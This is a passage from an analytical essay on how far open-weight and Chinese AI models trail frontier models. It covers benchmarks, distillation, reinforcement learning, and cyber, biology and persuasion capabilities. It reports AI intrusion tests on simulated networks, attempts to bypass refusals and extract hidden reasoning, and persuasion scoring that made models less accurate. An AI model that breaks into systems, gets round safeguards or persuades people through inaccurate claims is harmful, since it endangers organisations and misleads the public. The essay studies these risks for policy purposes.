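These results arise partly because the mathematics tests are too easy. GPT-5.5 solved every problem on OTIS-AIME, so no follower could have beaten it there. Gaps in points also understate differences near the top of the scale. On GPQA, V4 Pro gets 9.6% of the questions wrong, about twice GPT-5.5's 4.5%. On PortBench, it fails 56% of the test cases, about two and a half times GPT-5.5's 22%. The two ratios are similar, although the gap in points is much larger on PortBench.

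That argument doesn't work for GLM-5.2. It matched Opus 4.8 on GPQA, where GPT-5.5's higher score shows that both had room to improve, but it was 19 points behind Opus on PortBench. Results from before scores on the mathematics tests neared the maximum are also mixed. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (CAISI, 2025) compared a Moonshot reasoning model with two older American ones.

| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
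|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 82.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 84.3 | 91.9 | 66.7 |
| GPQA | 83.8 | 86.9 | 78.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 56.2 | 63.0 | 66.7 |

Kimi's relative performance depends heavily on which leading model it is compared with. It leads Opus 4 by 11 and 18 points in mathematics, as the usual explanation would predict, but trails it by 10 points in software repair, even though tests can check repairs. Anthropic had probably put more effort into coding than into contest mathematics, which would fit Karpathy's amendment that models improve where labs care. Against GPT-5, Kimi is less than one problem ahead on SMT and about as far behind on OTIS-AIME as on SWE-bench.

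#### Public and private tests

Followers may also do better on tests they can see. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as models released two months earlier, rather than eight months earlier. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4–6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8–10 months on eight private ones.

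This could happen without anyone training on the test questions. A developer that tracks its SWE-bench score will naturally collect practice tasks that resemble SWE-bench, and the resulting skill may not extend to rewriting a whole program in another language. Private tests may also differ from public ones in difficulty or length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exposure to public tests. Exposure can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-5.2 is 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public.

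#### The cost of practice

A porting task for RLVR needs a working program, the right compilers, an isolated computer and a thorough set of tests, while a mathematics problem needs only a question and an answer. A developer needs thousands of such porting tasks. The attempts are also longer. CAISI allowed a million weighted tokens per attempt on PortBench, counting each input token as a fraction of an output token. If a student used the full allowance, 16 attempts at one task would take 16 million weighted tokens, compared with 480,000 tokens for 16 solutions to a mathematics problem at 30,000 tokens each.

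That favours companies with more computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the United States' computing power advantage over China at about nine to one.

But ARC-AGI-2 doesn't fit well here. Its puzzles have exact answers and need no elaborate software environment, so practising on similar ones should be fairly cheap, yet V4 Pro was still 33 points behind. The PortBench scores also vary widely among the leaders. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 17 points, nearly as large a gap as the one between Opus and GLM-5.2, although Opus was ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified. PortBench may partly measure how efficiently a model uses its token budget, in which case a model that reasons at length would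 lose points because it ran out of tokens, even if it could write the code.

GPT-5.4 mini is the hardest case to explain by the followers' circumstances. OpenAI has plenty of compute, its own training environments and direct access to its best models, yet its small model scores 41 on PortBench, 73 on SWE-bench Verified and 87 on GPQA, all within three points of V4 Pro. V4 Pro's results therefore closely resemble those of a smaller, cheaper model from a leading company. The gap between such a model and the best one is visible on harder and longer tests but not on easy ones. Epoch AI treats OpenAI's mini models as students of its larger ones, so the pattern might also be typical of distilled models, whoever makes them. CAISI's results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

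### What human votes add

None of these tests covers fiction, advice or other open-ended writing, where followers should do worst according to the usual explanation. The nearest substitute is blind voting on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena). *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier* (Tunguz, 2026) tracks Arena ratings from 2023 to 2026. Open models repeatedly caught up with the leading closed models, first with DeepSeek-R1 and most recently with Kimi K3, but never clearly led.

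Those votes don't rely on a checker, so parity is better than we would expect from the usual explanation. But votes measure ability only roughly. Epoch AI notes that voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Many everyday prompts are easy enough for both models, so general preference ratings have a problem similar to the saturation of the mathematics tests. The ratings Tunguz uses also combine every kind of prompt. To learn whether followers trail in writing, someone would have to separate out the writing prompts or have skilled readers compare longer pieces from both kinds of model.

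### How far behind in December 2026?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to when the weights of an open model with the same score became public. The scores come from the Progress Index, a combined measure from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1, so Chinese companies aren't the only ones trailing the frontier.

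A follower's lag is smallest when it releases a model and grows every day until its next release. By December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337, level with Claude Fable 5.1, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. However, Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on October 23, 12 days before it released the weights, and counting from then would shorten the lag at release to 52 days. Leading companies may also have reached these scores with private models well before releasing any model that did.

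The estimated gap can depend more on the measure than on the model. The middle column below comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses another index from Artificial Analysis. CAISI gives no figure in months for GLM-5.2, but it judged the model similar to GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier.

| Model | CAISI | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Raschka, at release |
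|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 2.2 months | – |
| GLM-5.2 | about 6 months | 3.4 months | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | – | 3.1 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | – | 2.1 months |

The difference between the CAISI column and the last one does not show that Chinese models are catching up rapidly. Even within CAISI's column, the fall in the lag from eight months to six is uncertain, because the later assessment left out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests. Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average lag of the best open-weight models at four months for early 2026.

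Kimi K3 launched 37 days after Claude Fable 5. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the published benchmarks, taken at face value, suggest K3 had caught up, but argues that the answer depends on which benchmarks one uses. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber, so it can't show whether K3 repeats the pattern of strong mathematics and weak PortBench scores. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis scored K3.1 Pro at 55 at launch, two points above GPT-6 Astra and three below Claude Opus 5.5. That average is impressive, but it can't show where the remaining gap lies.

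### Do followers still need teachers?

K3.1 Pro appears to use the same base model as K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot attributes the improvement to much more reinforcement learning, carried out jointly across hundreds of kinds of task. If the company is right, a follower made considerable progress mainly through this additional training.

Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that this is now the normal route. He thinks distillation mostly solves the cold start problem, and the large gains then come from RLVR. The hard parts of RLVR are building varied environments that resist reward hacking and reducing noise in the checkers, and a teacher's answers don't solve either problem. If Chinese companies lost access to American models, they could start with rejection sampling on their own outputs, or pay Chinese experts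 to write solutions, much as American companies pay experts now. He thinks they distil because it is cheaper. Zyphra also distils, so he has first-hand experience of the practice, but his company also benefits from it.

His main example is R1-Zero, which had no worked solutions to imitate. It shows that a model can learn without a teacher, but not how much is lost without one. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a smaller model, imitation worked much better than reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero may also have learned a little from OpenAI's answers on the web, so even it may not have been entirely free of teachers.

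Others think the dependence is greater. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that distillation brings Chinese developers faster and larger gains than they would make alone and saves their limited compute. Once one company has absorbed those gains, others can learn from its open models, so Z.ai might benefit from Claude without querying it. Anthropic goes further and says that Chinese labs are close only because of their talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells Claude and wants tighter controls.

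Epoch AI takes a position in between. It estimates that distillation may cut the compute a follower needs by several times, but probably not by the ten times that would cancel the leaders' advantage. The evidence is thin. Olmo 3, for example, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it can't explain the whole result. Epoch AI also expects followers to need their own environments and reinforcement learning for reasoning, which is close to Millidge's point. Nathan Lambert objects on Interconnects that closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models remain in "perpetual catch-up" even as they master each task in turn.

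In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the useful question is what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. They separate capabilities that Chinese companies develop themselves from those derived from the United States, including through distillation, smuggled chips and purchased training environments. They single out distillation because its influence is plausibly significant and it is relatively fixable.

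We can't tell from a follower's current lag whether its progress depends on the leader. Suppose two followers both stay three months behind, one by improving through its own practice and the other by distilling each new model the leader releases. If the leader stopped improving, the first could catch up in about three months and keep improving, but the second would slow down as it ran out of new things to copy.

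A lasting loss of access would be more informative. Distillers now seem to collect far less data from Anthropic than before, but K3.1 Pro's short lag is weak evidence that Moonshot doesn't need that data, because a model built on K3 would keep whatever K3 had already learned. A new base model trained after access fell would be a better test. If the usual explanation is right, such a model should keep pace in mathematics and contest programming, and lose ground first on work that its developer has no good way to check.

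## Dangerous capabilities: cyber attack, biology and persuasion

If followers without access to leading models fall behind first on work they can't check, restricting access should protect the public better against some dangers than others. Governments and AI companies test models for dangerous capabilities including cyber attack, help with biological or chemical weapons, and persuasion. How far a follower could improve at each without a teacher depends on how attempts can be scored, how long scoring takes and how much it costs.

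### Cyber attack

Cyber attack is the easiest of the three to check. An attempt to break into a computer succeeds or fails, and the computer's behaviour shows which, so nobody has to judge the attempt by reading it. Defenders can check whether a repair worked in much the same way. By the usual explanation, followers should be able to practise by themselves and stay close to the leaders.

In mid-2026, leading open-weight models were fairly close to closed ones in cyber capability. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

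The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, the hardest of which usually require ten years of professional experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older. The higher figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model in cyber even when it was new.

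AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the technical skill for the next step. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup to them.

#### A short lag and a wide gap

GLM-5.2 looks much worse in the scores that CAISI published in July 2026. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning known software flaws into working attacks, and CTF Archive Diamond is a set of difficult security puzzles.

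| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as GPT-5.5 on the first test and 31 points lower on the second. As with its PortBench score, checkability can't explain why it lagged on these tests after catching up in contest mathematics.

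But CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, which agrees with AISI's result on short tasks. A short lag could still leave a wide gap in scores because the leading models were improving so fast. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's scores on security puzzles rose from 27% in August to 76% in November that year, so a developer exactly three months behind would have trailed by 49 percentage points.

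The lag can be converted into a difference in ability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If that pace holds, the leader can handle tasks longer than the follower's by a factor of

2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

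| Lag | Doubling every 8 months (AISI's November 2025 estimate) | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times as long | 1.8 times as long |
| 7 months | 1.8 times as long | 2.8 times as long |
| 10 months | 2.4 times as long | 4.4 times as long |

If a follower cuts its lag from seven months to four while the leaders speed up from the first rate to the second, it is no closer to them in relative ability. Newer models have exceeded AISI's earlier projections, so measuring the lag in months may make followers look closer than they are.

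Both sides have released newer models since July. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scores 100% on ExploitBench, although its version of the test may differ from CAISI's. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at writing attack code, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

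The followers' models cost less to run. At the developers' advertised rates, one full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro could therefore make 71 attempts for the price of one with Opus. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, there would be a 97% chance that at least one succeeded. Against a real organisation the attempts wouldn't be independent, because defenders who notice one can block the rest.

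#### The December network test

AISI planted weaknesses in its earlier networks for models to find. Its newest network, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed. The times and costs in the table are medians from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

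| Model | Successful runs | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on this network, so we can be 95% confident that its true success rate there is at least 78%. The runs are weaker evidence about other networks. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

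*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluation company Irregular, concludes that the older of the two models could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but was not able to attack fully hardened targets successfully. AISI's network followed many recommended defensive practices, so the two evaluators evidently mean different things by "hardened".

In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. A tester can confirm a break-in by examining the computer, but whether anyone would have noticed it depends on what the defenders are watching for. The uneven improvement would fit the usual explanation that models improve more at skills whose results are easy to verify, though one comparison between two models can't establish it.

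Zero Energy also gives an idea of how much money and time it takes to learn from realistic attempts. Checking the outcome is easy, but 16 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median would cost about $2,700 and take 246 hours of running time, which a developer could spread over many machines. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the network. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so it would have faced the cold start problem on the full task. A teacher should be most valuable to a follower in that situation. A follower can do much more without a teacher on shorter tasks that its model sometimes completes.

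### Why OpenAI treats distillation as a cyber risk

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) argues against the practice, which it defines as using another company's outputs without permission to build a similar model and releasing that model without comparable safeguards. As 日本時事新聞 summarises the reasoning, the ability to find weaknesses in software helps both defenders and attackers, and a model that can assist with biological research can also help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The original model may refuse such requests, but a student that copies its abilities may not copy its refusals. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* makes the same argument on behalf of the industry.

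OpenAI supported this claim with an experiment in which an Astra-class teacher worked on programming and defensive security tasks. Two students started from the same model. One trained on the summaries of the teacher's reasoning that users can see, and the other on the full reasoning, which OpenAI keeps hidden. Both then went through a light round of reinforcement learning and took two cyber tests, with a limit of about 520,000 weighted tokens.

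| Test and stage | Student taught with summaries | Student taught with full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, after imitation | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after imitation | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The student taught with full reasoning led throughout. OpenAI concludes from this that large amounts of full reasoning, even from authorised work, can give a student skills that extend beyond the original tasks, and that hiding the reasoning limits this transfer. But with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the student taught with summaries scored higher on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, 18.0 to 13.6. OpenAI says it will continue testing with other students and training procedures.

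The same numbers are less reassuring for a company that relies on hiding its model's reasoning, because reinforcement learning mattered more than which version of the teacher's reasoning the student saw. Reinforcement learning added 12 to 29 points, while the better teaching material added 6 to 12 points before reinforcement learning and 8 to 10 after it. On both tests, the student taught with summaries ended up well ahead of where the other student had been before reinforcement learning.

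Both students had a teacher, though. OpenAI did not report a third student that started from the same model and learned only from its own attempts, which would have shown how much of the final score depended on having a teacher. Neither student surpassed its teacher, and both fell far short if GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench is comparable.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping competitors from copying its models, but the safety argument is independent of that interest. Its strength depends on how much copying adds to what a follower could achieve without it, which the experiment does not establish.

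### Biology and chemistry

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that, on written tasks, models already outperform people with PhDs in biology and chemistry at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment went wrong.

A grader can compare the written answers in these tests with what experts know, so the tests have much the same strengths and weaknesses as medical questions graded by rubric. Laboratory work also depends partly on skills that experienced people have never needed to put into words, so a written protocol can include every step a grader looks for and still fail when someone tries it in the lab.

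A controlled study of novices randomly assigns people with little training to work with or without a model, then compares what the two groups achieve. A model that beats experts on a written test could still make little difference to a beginner, who may not know what to ask, recognise a bad answer, or have the manual skill to follow a good one. It could also help more than expected from its test scores, for example by keeping a beginner from giving up after a routine mistake. If participants only write a plan, the study still measures only what they can put on paper. To learn whether a model helps with practical work, researchers have to watch participants do it, using harmless exercises.

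Such studies are valuable for assessing risk but would be a very poor source of rewards for training. Suppose 10% of novices complete a harmless exercise without help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20% with help, a study needs about 200 people in each group, and it produces only one comparison between two conditions.

Laboratory experiments check a plan more directly than novices do, but they are still slow, and a language model can't practise by running them overnight in a data centre. They need equipment, materials and trained staff, and organisms take time to grow. Laws and safety committees restrict dangerous work in particular. The results are also noisy, because an experiment can fail for reasons unrelated to the plan.

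Software that predicts the results of experiments well can save researchers a lot of time, within the range of experiments it has learned from. But if its predictions are used as a reward, the software is a trained grader, which a student model can learn to exploit. Researchers can discover its errors only by running the experiments, so they still need to run them, though perhaps less often.

Automated laboratories can shorten another part of the delay by running many experiments in parallel and through the night. This helps most when people's time is the bottleneck, and much less when the slow step is the biology itself, the supply of materials or the permission to use them. Whether automation could bring rapid self-teaching in biology therefore depends on how much of the time goes to handling, which may differ between kinds of work. A laboratory that speeds up a routine measurement a hundredfold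 may do almost nothing for a project that depends on a rare material. These laboratories are also expensive, and their operators can see what a customer orders and refuse it.

It is also unclear how far followers trail in this domain. AISI warns that its cyber results don't support inferences about other capabilities. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.8 on GPQA, which includes biology and chemistry, so its general knowledge of both subjects is probably close to the leaders'. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models it tested, and in more detail, but the test counted an answer as compliance whether or not it was correct.

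In biology, a teacher can supply facts that the student never learned and can't get from practice. But much of biology is in published papers and textbooks, which a follower can use without querying anyone else's model. A teacher probably helps most with knowledge that is scattered, hard to interpret or rarely written down, though even a leading model may have little of the last kind.

### Persuasion

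Researchers can test an argument's persuasiveness by asking people what they think before and after hearing it, even though there is no correct answer to check the argument against. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking with a model that tried to persuade them, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

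Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making models more persuasive. In one, they trained Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the other, they trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion, and the system sent the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidate replies. The table shows the effects in percentage points, along with two other comparisons.

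| Change | Effect on opinions | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations (Llama) | +0.26, possibly chance | +4.89 |
| Choosing replies with the scoring model (Llama) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training (estimate) | +1.59 | – |

Imitation barely increased persuasiveness, but a scoring model based on changes in people's opinions increased it substantially. It raised the small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching or exceeding that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power might be able to build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on the largest models.

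That result is important, but the system was meant to show what a small open model can do, and it relied on a version of GPT-4o to score every reply. The Llama model also got at least 12 tries at each reply, while the GPT-4o it equalled got one. The scoring model only chose among replies and didn't change the Llama model's weights. This is therefore not a clear case of a student surpassing its teacher. An open model trained on the same conversations might score replies just as well, but the experiment didn't test that.

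The scoring model helped the leading closed models much less, adding 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which would give the scoring model less variation to choose from.

#### What the score costs and what it omits

Measuring persuasion is much faster than running a biology experiment, but it requires human participants. At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations take roughly 8,400 hours of participants' time. The measurements are also noisy. If opinions varied with a standard deviation of 25 points (an assumption for illustration), an experiment would need about 1,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2.32-point improvement.

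Predicting people's reactions costs less than asking them every time, and the experiment shows that the predictions can be good enough to be useful. But choosing the best of 12 replies optimizes only weakly against the scorer. A student trained against the scorer for thousands of steps might learn to exploit it, as happened with reward models for fiction, and only new conversations with people would reveal the problem.

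A change in opinion also doesn't show whether the model told the truth. The scorer made the Llama models slightly less accurate, and the newer GPT-4o was much more persuasive than its predecessor but also much less accurate. The inaccuracy was more likely a side effect that the score did nothing to prevent than the cause of the persuasion, because when the researchers told a model to make things up, its accuracy fell further but it became no more persuasive. A developer who wanted a persuasive and accurate model would need to check its facts separately, which someone running a dishonest campaign might not do.

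Training on people's reactions can make a model more persuasive than human experts, because the people reacting don't have to know how to argue. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI surpassed experts. Its first study compared AI with ordinary participants, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. They discussed social and political issues by text, and a model's speed is a considerable advantage in that format.

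It is less certain how much this matters outside experiments. Participants in the 2025 study were paid, although they needed only two exchanges to earn the fee and stayed for seven on average. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may not choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot in ordinary life. There may also be limits to how far any model can persuade anyone.

### What restricting access can protect

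The table below compares what a follower could teach itself with what it would need from others. Biology has two rows because the written and practical sides differ so much.

| Domain | What scores an attempt | Time and cost | Could be self-taught | Depends on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | The computer's behaviour | Short tasks are cheap; a whole network can take days and hundreds of dollars | Much of the technical skill, on tasks the model sometimes completes | A teacher helps with tasks it never completes; human defenders test whether it goes unnoticed |
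| Biology and chemistry on paper | Comparison with experts' knowledge | Seconds, once experts have written the standard | Fuller use of what the model already knows | A teacher or published sources for missing facts; experts for the standard |
| Biology and chemistry in practice | The result of an experiment | Slow, expensive and regulated | Very little | Physical trials and skilled people |
| Persuasion | Changes in people's opinions | Minutes per person, but thousands of people | Better choice among arguments, given enough reactions | Many participants; fact-checkers if accuracy matters |

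Companies restrict access to leading models by training them to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring use, and limiting or banning risky accounts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of attempts to bypass cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports applying stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk. Monitoring and account restrictions depend on the company running the model itself. Once someone can download the weights, the developer can't monitor their use, ban them or withdraw the model, and AISI notes that users with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

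Restrictions on a leading model therefore protect against misuse of its capabilities only until an open model catches up. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If open models still lag by the four to seven months that AISI measured in mid-2026, an open-weight model with similar cyber skills would appear between January and April 2027. AISI warns against reading its figure as a forecast, because it could not tell whether open models would repeat the large jumps that leading models made in spring 2026. The figure still gives defenders a rough idea of how long they have to find and fix weaknesses using the leading models before attackers have similar skills without the safeguards.

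Efforts to prevent distillation aim to lengthen that period. Since November, OpenAI's rules have barred customers from using its models to grade answers, rank them or select training data for competing models, so the company now protects its models' judgments as well as their text. In its own tests, updated defences cut the average success rate of attempts to extract reasoning on earlier questions from 54.0% to 0.2%. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) caution in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences that look effective right after distillation fail once the student has trained further.

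These defences also burden honest users. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that people who run AI agents need to see the reasoning, because it often shows the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. Tighter access can also hinder defenders, who need many of the skills that the restrictions keep from attackers.

Cutting off the teacher would probably slow a follower's progress in cyber attack without stopping it. The delay should be longest for long attacks that the follower's model never completes, which are also among the most dangerous. Nobody has published a good estimate of that delay. Making one would require comparing otherwise identical students with and without a teacher, and measuring the difference in months of progress as well as in benchmark points.

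In biology, restricting leading models could keep some expertise from people who would struggle to assemble it themselves. These restrictions would matter less as open models acquired the same written knowledge. Controls on materials and laboratories would still work, because they don't depend on which model someone has used.

Of the three dangers, persuasion is the one that restricting access to the largest models does least to prevent. A small open model with a good scorer has already matched the persuasiveness of a leading model from the previous year, and the scarce resource was data on people's reactions. Companies whose chatbots talk with millions of people can collect that data much more easily than a small follower can, so limiting outsiders' access would not restrict the developers with the most opportunity to train for persuasion.
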